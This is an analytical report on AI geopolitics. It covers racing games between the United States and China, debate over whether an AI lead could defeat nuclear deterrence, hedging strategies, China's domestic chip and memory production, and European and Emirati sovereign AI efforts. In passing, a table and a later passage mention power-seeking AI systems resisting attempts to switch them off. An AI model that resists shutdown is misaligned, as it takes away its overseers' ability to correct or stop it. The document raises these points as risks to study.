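When R is 1, each country does better by racing, whatever the other does, even though both would be better off if neither raced. This is a prisoner's dilemma. When R is 3, neither country wants to be the only one racing, so mutual restraint is stable. But a race is also stable, because a country that expects its rival to race does better by racing too.

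When its rival races, a country does better by racing too, because the model assumes that a single racer exposes both countries to the full risk. Holding back alone therefore gives up the advantage without making anyone safer. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that their results could change if two racers created more danger than one. Suppose the second racer raised the cost from 3 to 6. A country facing a racing rival would then get 1 from racing and 2.2 from holding back, so it would hold back.

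In another version of the model, the countries commit to a pace and earn ordinary returns from AI until AGI arrives. AGI has a fixed chance of arriving in each round. Restraint is easier to sustain if AGI seems far off. With R = 1 and a 10% chance of AGI each round, each country needs to earn only about 0.09 more per round from mutual restraint than it would from racing alone. If the chance is 50%, it needs to earn 0.8 more. Countries that would otherwise have been content with a steady pace could therefore start racing if they believed AGI was close.

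These countries can't attack or sabotage each other, but the United States and China can in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), another RAND publication. In the simplest game, which they play once, mutual cooperation produces the most economic growth, but both countries choose sabotage. This result comes from treating the situation as a prisoner's dilemma, in which sabotage is the better choice whatever the other side does. It would not follow if sabotage harmed the attacker more than it helped, for example by leading to a wider war.

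In Root's model, competition gets worse when Root adds repeated play, the option of a pre-emptive strike or "wonder weapons" that a breakthrough might produce. Cooperation becomes possible when the model includes shared dangers that build up over time, such as misuse, AI systems with the wrong goals and the spread of AGI to others. Root therefore agrees with Abraham and colleagues that fear of a common catastrophe can make restraint worthwhile for countries that care only about their own interests.

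Players who meet repeatedly can often sustain cooperation by threatening to retaliate, so it is surprising that repetition makes Root's competition worse. Abraham and colleagues find that such threats can work in their model if AGI is unlikely to arrive soon and the benefits of restraint are large enough in the meantime. Fearon gives the example of two gunslingers who would both rather live in peace than have a gunfight, but would each most like to shoot the other in the back. Threats don't work here because a dead gunslinger can't retaliate. They would also fail if an AI lead let one state permanently disable the other.

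Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, are more optimistic about cooperation. They assume that the first state to build superintelligence, meaning AI that vastly exceeds humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, would gain a decisive military advantage, and that governments know this and care most about survival. People who want the United States to race often make similar assumptions. Katzke and Futerman argue that if these assumptions are true, racing is self-defeating.

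Rivals would have a strong reason to attack an American project before it succeeded. They might hold off if America could hide its progress, if they didn't understand what was at stake, or if they expected to win the race. But Katzke and Futerman think that secrecy would probably fail, that a rival unaware of the stakes would give America no reason to race, and that a rival confident of winning would mean the race was dangerously close.

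Winning the AI race would also be dangerous. Only a very fast jump in capability would give one state a decisive advantage, since others could keep up with slow progress, and a fast jump would leave little time to learn how to control the system. Even if the United States could control it, the few people in charge would have as great an advantage over American institutions as over foreign armies, and could end the democracy that the race was meant to protect from China.

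Katzke and Futerman conclude that states face a trust dilemma, in which each prefers to hold back as long as the other does too. In their illustration, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets nothing. With these numbers, a state should hold back if it thinks there is more than about an 11% chance that its rival will do the same. But this threshold depends heavily on the low payoff for racing alone. If that payoff were 9, the chance would have to be more than 50%.

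If leading in frontier AI gives a state a decisive advantage, racing is more dangerous, but coming second is also much worse. In the RAND model, this raises both R and A − B, so the premise doesn't settle which number is more accurate.

In another of Katzke and Futerman's examples, America thinks that building superintelligence carries a 10% risk of losing control of it. If America holds back, it expects a 20% chance that China will go ahead, which it would consider equally disastrous whether or not China kept control. A government concerned only with national survival would choose the 10% risk, even though it would be putting everyone's lives at risk. If going ahead also carried an independent 15% risk of an equally disastrous war, the total risk would be 23.5% and America would hold back. An agreement that reduced the chance of a Chinese project to below 10% would also lead America to hold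 back.

Fearon thinks two states should be able to resolve a pure trust dilemma just by talking. But a government that secretly hoped to win the race would make the same promises as one that wanted restraint. Katzke and Futerman therefore rely on verification. They think inspectors could tell a superintelligence project from civilian AI, and that the project would have few links to the rest of the economy. Both claims look doubtful while frontier models also serve ordinary customers.

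## Could falling behind in AI threaten a nuclear-armed state's survival?

In the worked example, the declining state accepted a ruinous war only when it thought conceding would mean its own destruction. Specialists disagree about whether a rival's lead in AI could ever put a nuclear power in that position. If it could, a government might consider measures that would be reckless against an ordinary commercial or military rival.

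Since the late 1950s, the near certainty of retaliation has discouraged nuclear powers from attacking each other on a large scale. This protection depends on a secure second strike, meaning nuclear forces that can retaliate after any first attack. A rival seeking a decisive strategic advantage would have to get around those forces. A lagging government fears that its rival will use such an advantage to threaten the country's survival, which Patell and Guest call "trampling." They warn that a government might think it worth risking nuclear war to prevent this.

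### How a lead might become decisive

*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2025) sets out the argument for a decisive advantage in its supporters' own words. Supporters argue that the first country whose AI systems do most of the work of improving AI would improve them faster than its rivals could, so its lead would grow. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, thinks a lead of a few months could then mean having AI far beyond human level while rivals have AI that is roughly human-level. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, has written that a temporary lead might become a durable one.

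The same lead can matter more when AI progresses faster. Suppose the amount of research that AI systems can do doubles every six months. A country six months behind can then do half as much research as the leader. If the doubling time falls to one month, a country six months behind can do only one sixty-fourth as much.

The leader would then have to turn better AI into military power. Aschenbrenner expects superhuman hacking, billions of drones and perhaps robot factories that build thousands of interceptors for every enemy missile. He thinks the advantage would be decisive even against nuclear weapons. Hendrycks, the former Google chief Eric Schmidt and the entrepreneur Alexandr Wang compare a country that alone has superintelligence to the conquistadors facing the Aztecs. In *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, Mitre (2025) told the US Senate that AI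 might enable a "splendid first cyber strike" that left the victim unable to retaliate. But the retaliation in his example is another cyberattack, and preventing nuclear retaliation would be much harder.

Economic growth might pay for all this. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) cites a forecast by William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse that AI could produce a century's worth of technological progress in a decade. It also cites a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI experts, in which more than half gave at least even odds that technological progress would speed up more than tenfold within five years of AI outperforming people at most tasks.

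In the last step, the leader uses its advantage to shut down every other AI programme, by threats or by force. Aschenbrenner would prefer to offer China a deal. The United States would promise not to interfere in China's affairs and would share the benefits of superintelligence, in return for limits on the technology's spread. The commitment problem would make such an offer hard to believe.

### What it would take to disarm a nuclear power

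*An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) explains how a state that leads in AI might disable a rival's nuclear deterrent. The attacker would have to find and destroy the victim's submarines and mobile launchers, score almost direct hits on its missile silos, and stop it from launching its missiles in response to sensor warnings of the attack. It would also have to shoot down any missiles that survived. Pimpale thinks expense, rather than physics, has prevented this so far. He believes AI could cut the cost of developing and building military hardware tenfold by the mid-2030s.

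Submarines are the hardest targets to find. Radar satellites can detect a moving submarine's wake in certain conditions, and Pimpale thinks laser satellites could find even a stationary submarine within about 200 metres of the surface in clear weather. Neither type of satellite could follow a submarine continuously, so the attacker would also need autonomous underwater drones. The attacker would put tens of thousands of interceptors into orbit to stop surviving missiles. More accurate missiles would let it use smaller warheads, which might reduce deaths from millions to tens of thousands. Pimpale fears that this would make leaders less reluctant to attack.

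The cost argument is weaker than it looks because Pimpale's illustration assumes a larger cost cut than he forecasts. In it, a missile costs $1 million and an interceptor $10 million, so the state that relies on interceptors loses the spending contest. He then supposes that AI cuts the cost of an interceptor a hundredfold, to $100,000. The tenfold cut he forecasts would bring it to $1 million, the same as the missile.

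Pimpale's evidence from two rocket companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace, doesn't support a tenfold cost reduction either. Research, development and administration make up roughly half to 70% of their spending. If AI did all of that work for free and other costs stayed the same, total costs would fall by a factor of two or three. The rest of the saving would have to come from manufacturing, testing and components. Pimpale expects some of it to, since a $100,000 navigation device for satellites may contain only a few thousand dollars' worth of parts. But he also assumes that the victim's costs don't fall at all, even though a state only months behind in AI could soon build cheaper missiles and decoys of its own.

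### Fearon's reply

Fearon's work on the commitment problem helps explain why a state might fight early, but he doesn't think AI gives nuclear powers much reason to do so. In *One Does Not Simply Dismiss the Nuclear Revolution*, his chapter in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, he argues that AI, including AGI and superintelligence, is unlikely to undo the protection that nuclear weapons provide.

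Nuclear weapons let a state destroy an enemy's cities without first defeating its army. A state with a larger economy or better conventional forces can therefore no longer conquer one that can retaliate with nuclear weapons. North Korea has less than half of South Korea's population and about 7% of America's, and its economy is tiny by comparison, yet its nuclear forces make it quite secure against invasion. Before nuclear weapons, it would have needed a powerful ally to be this secure.

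Fearon compares past conflicts between great powers to wrestling matches, which depend on size, strength and skill. A crisis between nuclear powers is more like an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a greater risk of nuclear war. A weaker state can win if it cares more about the outcome, and a state usually cares more about its own survival than its rival cares about conquering it. On this view, even explosive economic growth would give the leader only limited power to coerce a nuclear-armed rival.

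To overcome nuclear deterrence, AI would have to make possible either a disarming first strike or a nearly perfect defence. A first strike would have to hit submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden stockpiles at about the same time. Thousands of sensors, weapons and people would have to perform as planned in an operation that nobody could test in advance.

Testing matters because small differences in reliability can greatly change a strike's odds of success. If a strike depended on 1,000 independent steps and each worked 99.9% of the time, it would succeed only 37% of the time. At 99.99% per step, it would succeed about 90% of the time. Planners might be unable to tell which figure was right, and even the better one leaves a one-in-ten chance of retaliation. The true odds might be better or worse, because a real plan could survive some failures and one fault could cause many others.

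Defenders can also make the attacker's task harder by adding decoys and moving their weapons around. Edward Geist, whose work Fearon draws on, argues that combining all the sensor data needed to find every weapon may be computationally intractable, however good the AI. If AI made submarines easy to find in the oceans, the United States could move its missile submarines into Lake Superior and Russia could use Lake Baikal, where enemy submarine hunters couldn't reach them.

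Cyberattacks face similar obstacles. Nuclear powers already disconnect, or "air-gap", much of their weapons systems from outside networks, and could do so more strictly. Where they need radio links, they could combine encryption with printed tables of random codes. An attack that got through would probably disable the command system only temporarily. The attacker would still have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government before the victim recovered.

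A state can counter a rival's missile defences with decoys and missiles that change course unpredictably. It can also deliver nuclear weapons without missiles, for example by smuggling small bombs into the rival's country or sending underwater drones into its ports. Russia seems to have developed Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo designed to travel very long distances, partly because it was worried about American missile defence.

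Fearon concedes that he has no answer to an AI that could control the minds of generals or leaders. But he objects to a debate in which one side can answer every countermeasure by imagining another power for AI. He adds that if AI could do anything physics allows, racing to build it would make little sense, because no safeguards would be strong enough for people to trust even their own government with it.

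Fearon's argument depends on a state having well-protected nuclear forces, and it covers only the state's most important interests. It does not apply to countries without nuclear weapons or a nuclear-armed ally. A nuclear power could keep its territory and still lose a great deal. Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, would count China as "near-totally disempowered" if it merely stopped being a great power, an outcome Fearon's argument does not rule out.

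### Where AI could still matter

Fearon accepts that AI could help a state take territory from a country without nuclear weapons, or territory that a nuclear power doesn't consider vital. Drones, for example, helped Azerbaijan conquer Nagorno-Karabakh. China might use better targeting to disable American forces in the western Pacific at the start of an attack on Taiwan. Once several states have advanced AI, though, he expects it to favour defenders, because attackers expose themselves as they cross ground.

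The effect of cyberattacks on conventional war depends on whether one side or both can carry them out. If both sides could break into each other's military systems, neither could be sure that its own systems would work, and both might be more reluctant to start a war. If only one side could break into the other's systems and also clear intruders out of its own, it might have a large advantage for a while, though Fearon doesn't know whether that is realistic.

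He also expects delays before an AI system's ideas can be used in war, because a country must first build the factories, make the equipment and train the forces. The biggest military gains may therefore go to the country that uses AI to make its arms industry much more efficient. Mitre draws a similar lesson from the history of military innovation, in which adopting a technology has mattered more than inventing it first.

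Mitre's testimony draws on a paper in which he and Joel Predd, also of RAND, identified five national security problems that AGI might cause. Fearon assesses the same five problems in his chapter.

| Problem | Example from Mitre | Fearon's view |
|---|---|---|
| Decisive "wonder weapons" | A cyberattack that prevents any cyber retaliation | Too unlikely to justify an intense arms race or pre-emptive attack |
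| A shift in the balance of power | Armed forces that adopt AGI at scale gain influence | Too unlikely to justify an intense arms race or pre-emptive attack |
| Non-experts with weapons of mass destruction | AI explains how to make virulent malware | Deserves more attention |
| AI systems that act on their own | A system resists attempts to turn it off | No considered view |
| Instability | Rivals misjudge each other and arm or strike early | Deserves somewhat more attention |

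Fearon worries most about the third problem and about AI-assisted propaganda that could destroy trust within a society. He thinks that if AI enabled anyone to design and release a deadly, infectious pathogen, more than one of the world's 8 billion people would try. Nuclear retaliation is little use against a terrorist who has no territory. The United States and China have a common interest in preventing such attacks, but the biological research that could enable them also has enormous benefits, which makes it hard to control.

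### Brief advantages and short leads

Fearon's argument relies on defenders finding countermeasures, which could take a long time. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) gives the example of America's first Columbia-class missile submarine, which began construction in 2020 and should be finished in 2031. If AI revealed a weakness in such a submarine within a couple of years, a state might not be able to build a replacement in time, even if it knew how.

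Attackers face delays as well. According to Pimpale, the United States plans to launch the first satellite of its new radar constellation in 2028, and his scheme would need a large constellation as well as the interceptors. A threatened state can also disperse its mobile launchers, keep bombers in the air and prepare to launch its missiles on warning, all of which are quicker than building a submarine. These steps would make a disarming strike harder but an accidental war more likely. A short period of vulnerability therefore seems more likely to produce a dangerous crisis than a safe opportunity for conquest.

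An attacker would also have to be confident that it could disarm its enemy. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) gives a formula in which a nuclear first strike is worthwhile only if the prize is worth more than (I + (1 − π)D)/π, where π is the chance of disarming the enemy, D is the damage from retaliation if the strike fails, and I is the loss from making the attempt. If D is 100 and I is 1, the prize must be worth more than 102 when the chance of success is 50%, about 12 when it is 90%, and about 2 when it is 99%. An attacker that couldn't tell whether its chance was 50% or 90% would have little idea whether to strike.

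The same work reaches a much bleaker conclusion about AI, because it assumes that the first country to build and control AGI will dominate its rivals completely. Under that assumption, the losing country cannot retaliate, so waiting doesn't make a catastrophe any less likely. But Fearon argues that retaliation would still be possible. If so, the nuclear formula would be the better guide.

A lead of a few months might not be enough to dominate a rival. Delaney points out that no single threshold of superintelligence gives victory to whichever country reaches it a week before its rival. The outcome depends on the size of the gap. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, imagine AI advancing through numbered levels. A country at level 30 might be able to dominate one at level 15 but not one at level 29.

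The country behind might also try to stay close by stealing the leader's models or by using distillation, which means training its own model on the outputs of a stronger one. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum report that AI companies were generally thought to be at level two or three on a five-level security scale, and only level five would keep out the most capable states. But Delaney notes that China's shortage of compute might keep it from competing even if it had the same model as the leader.

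An intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, could make a short lead much more valuable. If technology advanced ten times as fast as it does now, a six-month lead would equal five years of progress at today's pace. Yet the United States had a monopoly on atomic weapons for about four years and did not disarm the Soviet Union. To disarm a rival using AI, the leader would have to turn its designs into working weapons before the rival caught up, while keeping control of an AI that was improving at that speed.

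### Acting on a false belief

Even if Fearon is right, a government might start a war because it believes otherwise. Mueller, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, argues that stability depends more on what leaders believe about AGI than on how fast it is really approaching. Rendall and colleagues add that unjustified fears of a first strike could still make states quick to strike in a crisis. Pimpale expects nuclear powers to enlarge their arsenals and shorten their decision times before anyone has built the systems he describes.

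Delaney thinks there is about a 70% chance that China would expect to be disempowered if the United States alone developed superintelligence. This is a personal judgement and may be too high. Many influential people in China doubt that today's kind of AI will lead to superintelligence. Rendall and colleagues think policymakers are likely to dismiss the idea as science fiction until they have concrete evidence, and so be less likely to start a preventive war. They also find it hard to imagine a state attacking a nuclear power over activity that looks harmless.

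Clear signs of an intelligence explosion could change that. Rendall and colleagues point to the Cuban missile crisis, when the United States was willing to risk nuclear war. AI would also be harder to assess than missiles, which each side can count. One government might enter a crisis without knowing that its rival had broken into its military systems, and both might expect to win. Expert advice may not help much. A discussion published by 80,000 Hours included the warning that nuclear specialists don't necessarily keep up with the latest AI breakthroughs.

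The leading state could also overestimate its advantage and make demands that its rival would rather fight than accept. Delaney distinguishes a decisive advantage, which would let a state defeat any rival, from an overwhelming one, which would let it do so with almost no losses. A state with only a decisive advantage might still lose several cities in a war it won.

### The risk that winners share

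Rendall and colleagues think Fearon is too quick to discount superintelligence on the grounds that nobody can yet conceive of it. They point out that viruses were hard to conceive of before modern medicine, but biological warfare turned out to be a real risk. They suggest that humans trying to work out whether superintelligence could disarm a nuclear power might be like gorillas trying to work out how humans could defeat them. This is a good reason to avoid certainty, but it applies equally to confident predictions that superintelligence would give its owner control of the world.

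Their main argument is that each country racing for superintelligence risks losing the race, provoking a war or losing control of the AI. The first two risks are familiar from earlier arms races, but the third is new and threatens the winner as much as the loser. In the 2023 survey, 40% of researchers thought there was at least an even chance of power-seeking AI emerging by 2043. Such a system might pursue goals that harmed people without being hostile to them, and it would have good reason to stop anyone from switching it off.

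For a country that has fallen behind, the leader's carelessness could be as dangerous as its success. Delaney notes that an American superintelligence that escaped control would be no better for China than one the United States used to dominate the world. China's nuclear weapons might deter Washington, but they would not improve an American laboratory's safety work. If China cut corners to catch up, it would add a second project that might lose control of its AI.

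Rendall and colleagues want the United States to prioritise AI safety, both alone and with other countries, and to share any solutions it finds. During the Cold War, the United States gave the Soviet Union information about permissive action links, devices that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons, because a Soviet accident would have endangered Americans too. Rendall and colleagues also worry that American talk of a race could persuade China to start racing.

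## How can a state keep its options open without confronting its rival?

Fearon may be right that nuclear weapons would protect a country whose rival pulled ahead in AI, but few governments would want to rely on that alone. Those that also prepare for the chance that he is wrong are hedging. Kuik (2021), in *Getting hedging right*, defines hedging as seeking insurance when both the uncertainty and the stakes are high. A hedging state avoids taking sides between competing powers and balances each move towards one with a move the other way, so that it has a fallback whatever happens.

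Kuik's *Light or Heavy Hedging* (2020) concerns the smaller countries of Southeast Asia, which have to live with both China and the United States. Such a country could back the wrong power, be dragged into that power's conflicts or be abandoned by it. Under the paper's strict test, a state hedges only if it takes no side, adopts measures that counteract each other, and uses them to protect its gains and build a fallback. A state that drops any of these is balancing (working against a power) or bandwagoning (siding with one).

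Great powers can hedge in a looser sense, even though they can't stay neutral in their own rivalry. *Strategic hedging and the future of Asia-pacific stability* (Medeiros, 2005) describes the United States and China doing this to each other. Both stressed engagement while modernising their armed forces and building security ties with other Asian states. Each was unsure of the other's intentions and did not speak openly about the military side of its own policy.

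A hedge's value depends on how soon it works. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that there is a 10% chance that a rival's AI lead turns dangerous in the next ten years, with each year equally likely. An unprepared country would then lose 100 and a prepared one 40. A hedge that works immediately cuts the expected loss by 6, so it is worth buying for less than 6. A hedge that takes eight years to build helps only if the danger comes in the last two years, so it is worth 1.2. The state could save money by waiting to build until it saw signs of danger, but only if those signs came at least eight years ahead.

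Some small states hedge successfully and others suffer serious harm. *When Hedging Fails* (Korolev, 2025) reviews work by Goh, Kuik and others and attributes the difference to how uncertain the balance between the great powers is, whether the small state can get protection, and how prudent its leaders are. While the balance is uncertain, the great powers put less pressure on small states and mistakes do less harm. Once the rivalry hardens, a small state needs protection more and has a harder time arranging it. Georgia under Mikheil Saakashvili and Ukraine under Viktor Yanukovych failed at hedging and lost much of their control over their own affairs. Malaysia, Vietnam and the Philippines have so far avoided an explicit choice between China and America.

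Korolev accepts that five cases can only suggest a pattern. If the pattern holds for AI, the best time to build a hedge is before anyone knows how much the rival's lead will matter, which is also when the spending is hardest to justify.

### What the hedge has to preserve

A country with its own compute can keep AI services running if a foreign supplier cuts it off, but building that compute is expensive. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimates that a Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia has cost $6.4 billion so far. The site has the computing power of 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips, which first shipped in 2022. That is 7% of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, in Tennessee, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. Epoch AI expects the Huawei site to reach 141,000 H100-equivalents by early 2028, at a total cost of $13.3 billion.

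Building a chip industry takes much longer than building a data centre. Epoch AI doubts that China will make its own advanced lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon, before 2030. Stockpiling is faster. Before American controls took effect in December 2024, Chinese firms bought more than 10 million stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the fast memory that sits beside the processor in most leading AI chips. That was enough for one to two million Huawei chips, but Epoch AI expects it to run out in 2026, which would mean the stockpile delayed the effect of the controls by about two years.

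Chips are little use without people who know how to train models on them. When DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips, it couldn't complete a training run even with help from Huawei's engineers, and it went back to Nvidia. Engineers learn to fix such problems mostly by working with the hardware, so a country that uses only imported chips won't have many people who can switch to domestic ones in an emergency. Training new specialists takes years, and they can emigrate once they qualify.

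A state that can copy quickly limits how long a rival's breakthrough stays exclusive. Because it knows the breakthrough is possible, it can skip many of the leader's failed experiments. It can also study published research and open-weight models, or use distillation. This costs less than making the breakthrough first, but the follower must keep a large laboratory and enough compute ready, even in years when there is little worth copying. Leicht, in *AI Grand Strategy & The Rest of the World*, points out that fast followers also affect the leader's choices. If others soon reproduce a model and release it, the leader gains little by restricting access to its own version.

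Resilience to cyberattack means finding and fixing software flaws, isolating important networks and being able to run power grids and hospitals while under attack. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes "Robot Insurgency", one of a series of RAND exercises about the aftermath of AGI. Participants wanted rapid analysis of AI and cyber incidents, tougher critical infrastructure and a detailed response plan in place before any crisis. These measures would also help against criminals and out-of-control AI, so they are useful even if the rival never attacks. But private companies own many of the systems, and each would rather not pay for protection that mostly benefits others.

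A secure second-strike capability protects a nuclear power's survival even if everything else fails, but a new missile submarine can take more than a decade to build. Countries without nuclear weapons have to rely on an ally's, which is one reason their hedges look so different from those of nuclear powers.

### China's home-grown chips

China's programme to replace foreign chips has already changed its home market. The Standard's *Nvidia's China AI-chip share falls as Huawei closes gap, report finds* (2026) gives figures from the research firm IDC for the first half of 2026. Nvidia shipped 678,000 AI chips to China, 44% fewer than a year earlier, and its market share fell to 34%. Huawei shipped 572,000 and had 28% of the market. Li's *China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training* (2026) puts the combined share of all Chinese makers at more than half.

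Beijing has encouraged this shift by promoting domestic chips and making companies seek approval before they import the Nvidia chips that Washington still allows. ServerNews' *Глава Huawei*, a Russian trade report, gives Huawei head Eric Xu's reasoning for the shift. Xu admitted that Chinese chips are less powerful than imported ones but said that their supply is guaranteed. He argued that China can't accept a future in which outsiders decide what it may buy. He also conceded that Huawei can't yet make enough chips to meet demand at home.

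Counting chips makes the programme look more advanced than it is. *Several Chinese chipmakers post upbeat Q3 earnings* (2026), in the state-run Global Times, cites a forecast that China's shipments of high-end AI chips will rise 83% to 5 million in 2026. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make about 1.5 million chips this year, about a quarter of Nvidia's 5.9 million. But Nvidia's chips are much more powerful on average, so Huawei's output of compute, measured in H100-equivalents, will be about 880,000, less than 4% of Nvidia's 23 million.

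Memory is the main bottleneck. *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* (Downing, 2026) found that no Chinese company was yet making high-bandwidth memory (HBM) in volume, although Huawei was shipping some without naming its source. Epoch AI's breakdown of Huawei's production for 2026 shows how the company copes with this bottleneck.

| Huawei chip | Units in 2026 | Likely source of memory |
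|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | Slower, cheaper memory that Chinese firms can make |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | Stockpiled Samsung HBM and HBM smuggled in 2025 |
| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese HBM |
| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled HBM |

About a third of these chips depend on foreign memory, most of which China can't legally buy again, and half use slower memory. Huawei designed the 950PR for the stage when a model reads a user's request, because slow memory does less harm there than when the model writes its answer. This makes clever use of what China has, but it leaves Huawei with fewer chips for other work.

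Epoch AI estimates that if Huawei had only Chinese HBM, its output would stay at around 1% of Nvidia's until 2028. That share could rise afterwards, because China's largest memory maker, CXMT, plans to expand its HBM production from 5,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 100,000 in 2028, according to estimates that Epoch AI uses. The worldwide memory shortage is helping CXMT pay for the expansion. Its revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was about seven times its level a year earlier.

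In an optimistic scenario, Huawei would produce between 12 and 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030. That is between half and four-fifths of what Nvidia is making in 2026, though Nvidia would still be far ahead by 2030. It would be a lot of compute for a country that mainly wants to run good models in its own factories and offices, but it would be much less useful for catching up with American training runs.

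Huawei tries to make up for weak chips by connecting more of them. It planned to ship a system of 8,192 chips by the end of 2026, while Nvidia's standard rack has 72. In Nvidia's rack, every chip can exchange data with every other chip at full speed. Huawei can't manage this with thousands of chips, so engineers have to divide the work to keep the heaviest traffic between neighbouring chips. Epoch AI thinks this could narrow the gap in practice, but Huawei hasn't published the measurements needed to tell by how much.

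Many supposedly domestic chips also depend on foreign factories. Most Chinese chip companies only design chips and hire others to make them, including TSMC in Taiwan and Samsung in South Korea, according to *海外代工受限，谁来承接国产芯片转回订单？* (2026) in the business newspaper Economic Observer (经济观察报). When an American rule restricting this work took effect on 19 November, shares in the chip designer Enflame fell by 20% in a day, and those of its competitor MetaX by almost 15%. Epoch AI estimates that China is still 2.7 times as exposed as the United States to disruptions in the supply of semiconductors.

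### Following fast and giving models away

China can also hedge by making better use of models that are slightly behind the best. BCG (2026) describes China as a consistent "fast follower" that concentrates on using AI across the economy. A company whose work needs only a competent model loses little by being half a year behind. ORF Middle East, a think tank, judges that Chinese open-weight models are now good enough for most business tasks, at a fraction of the price of American proprietary ones. Chinese government agencies, internet companies and telecoms firms are also buying chips built for specific jobs, such as running finished models. Shipments of these chips rose by nearly 80% in the first half of 2026.

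Releasing the weights extends this insurance abroad. Washington can't switch off a model that a company in Brazil or Germany has already downloaded, so American pressure has less effect on China's foreign users. Leicht adds that China had few alternatives. A country behind in both chips and models can't gain much influence by withholding them, but it can undercut the leader with low prices and easy terms.

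Open models might also help Chinese chipmakers. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* reports that some popular models already run on Chinese chips and that developers have begun to train others on them. Epoch AI expects labs that publish their designs to find it easier to share details with Huawei, which can then improve its software and future chips. DeepSeek recently released tools that make Huawei's Ascend chips easier to use. For now, this matters mostly inside China because Huawei has so few chips to export.

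The strategy has drawbacks besides the low revenue of China's AI companies. Anyone can use an open-weight model, including China's military rivals. Leicht warns that if such models became dangerous enough in the hands of criminals or terrorists, even China might have to stop releasing its best ones.

Fast following also depends on what the leader reveals. A Chinese lab can study an American model once customers are using it, but it can learn much less about one that an American company uses only internally. If the leading companies kept their best systems private for a year instead of a few months, the follower might not know what to copy.

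### Advice to the leader

American policy on AI has so far focused more on staying ahead and holding China back than on hedging. In a RAND paper, *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) instead recommend a strategy that does not aim to win an all-out race to AGI or to slow it down. They think such a race, driven by the belief that the first country to reach AGI will gain an overwhelming and lasting advantage, would itself seriously endanger the United States.

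The name recalls nuclear forces that can "ride out" an attack, so that leaders don't have to launch at the first warning. Frelinger and Mueller want the United States to be in a similar position whatever course AI takes. The country would make its AI industry and the systems around it more resilient, and develop ways to counter new AI-enabled weapons as they appeared. A rival would then have less to gain from an attack, and an American president would have less reason to order one out of fear. They hope this would also leave later leaders as many options as possible.

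The plan's resilience measures look sensible under almost any forecast. The countermeasures are riskier because they must keep pace with weapons that don't exist yet, and some could threaten the rival. A system that shot down AI-guided drones would probably reassure everyone except a potential invader, but one that could also intercept nuclear missiles might persuade China that America was preparing a first strike.

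Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, makes an economic case for resilience. A country's net benefit from AI is what it gains minus what it loses to accidents, misuse and disruption, so the winner of the race to develop AI could still end up behind. As an illustration, suppose that AI adds 10% a year to one country's income but accidents and misuse take away 4%, while a slower but better-prepared country gains 9% and loses 2%. After ten years, income has grown by 79% in the first country and 97% in the second. A large enough difference in gains would reverse this result, but the example shows how resilience can help a state compete as well as protect it.

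*America Should Assume the Worst About AI* (Chorev and Predd, 2025) focuses more on planning. The September 11 attacks, the Arab revolutions and Russia's invasion of Ukraine each upset the foreign policy of a sitting American president. Policymakers could see many of the forces behind these events but had mostly failed to plan for the worst outcomes. Chorev and Predd want the government to prepare now for an AI crisis that could come within the decade, whether or not officials expect AI to advance quickly. Officials would work out which trade-offs a crisis would force and look for practical steps to reduce the risks.

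It makes sense for a government to assume the worst when writing plans, because plans cost far less than chip factories. But if it also assumed the worst when deciding what to build, and bought every hedge it might conceivably need, it would soon be spending as much as if it had decided to race.

### Europe and the Emirates

Countries without frontier developers have to hedge against their suppliers as well as their enemies. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* describes how an American order in June 2026 led Anthropic to suspend two of its leading models for all users. Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026) recommends "sovereign AI" strategies, which would let a country influence, develop and use AI in line with its own interests. The European Union and the United Arab Emirates have both begun to pursue such strategies, but in nearly opposite ways.

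The EU is pooling its resources. In July 2026 it invited groups of companies to propose "AI gigafactories", large computing centres that could train frontier models. ITPro's *Nokia and Nscale team up on new Nordic AI compute consortium* describes one proposal, which would link existing sites across the Nordic and Baltic countries. The EU is aiming for €30 billion (about $33 billion) of investment in AI capacity, well under half of the roughly $80 billion that Microsoft alone spent on AI infrastructure in 2025, by Chan's figures.

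On 3 December, France and the Netherlands announced joint projects by eight European companies, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *8 firms back projects to help EU compete in AI race* (2026). The French AI developer Mistral and ASML, a Dutch supplier of chip-making machines, will build computing capacity in Europe. BMW, Siemens, Airbus and ASML will set up chip design centres. Ursula von der Leyen, the head of the European Commission, said the United States and China had both restricted access to technology over the past year, so Europe should invest where dependence was riskiest.

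These projects are mostly pledges so far. They won't soon give Europe a model that rivals the American ones, but they could give it a usable fallback. Leicht argues in *Import Imperatives* that most middle powers would waste their money trying to build frontier models. He recommends that they combine domestic models somewhat below the frontier with several separate deals to import the best ones. A country that lost access to one supplier would still have another, and if every deal failed, its government and economy could carry on with the weaker domestic models.

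Open-weight models are the cheapest backup of this kind, but a country with few chips of its own would need to rent them from the same foreign companies it was trying to insure against. A downloaded model also falls further behind each month, so the backup stays useful only while someone keeps releasing better open-weight models.

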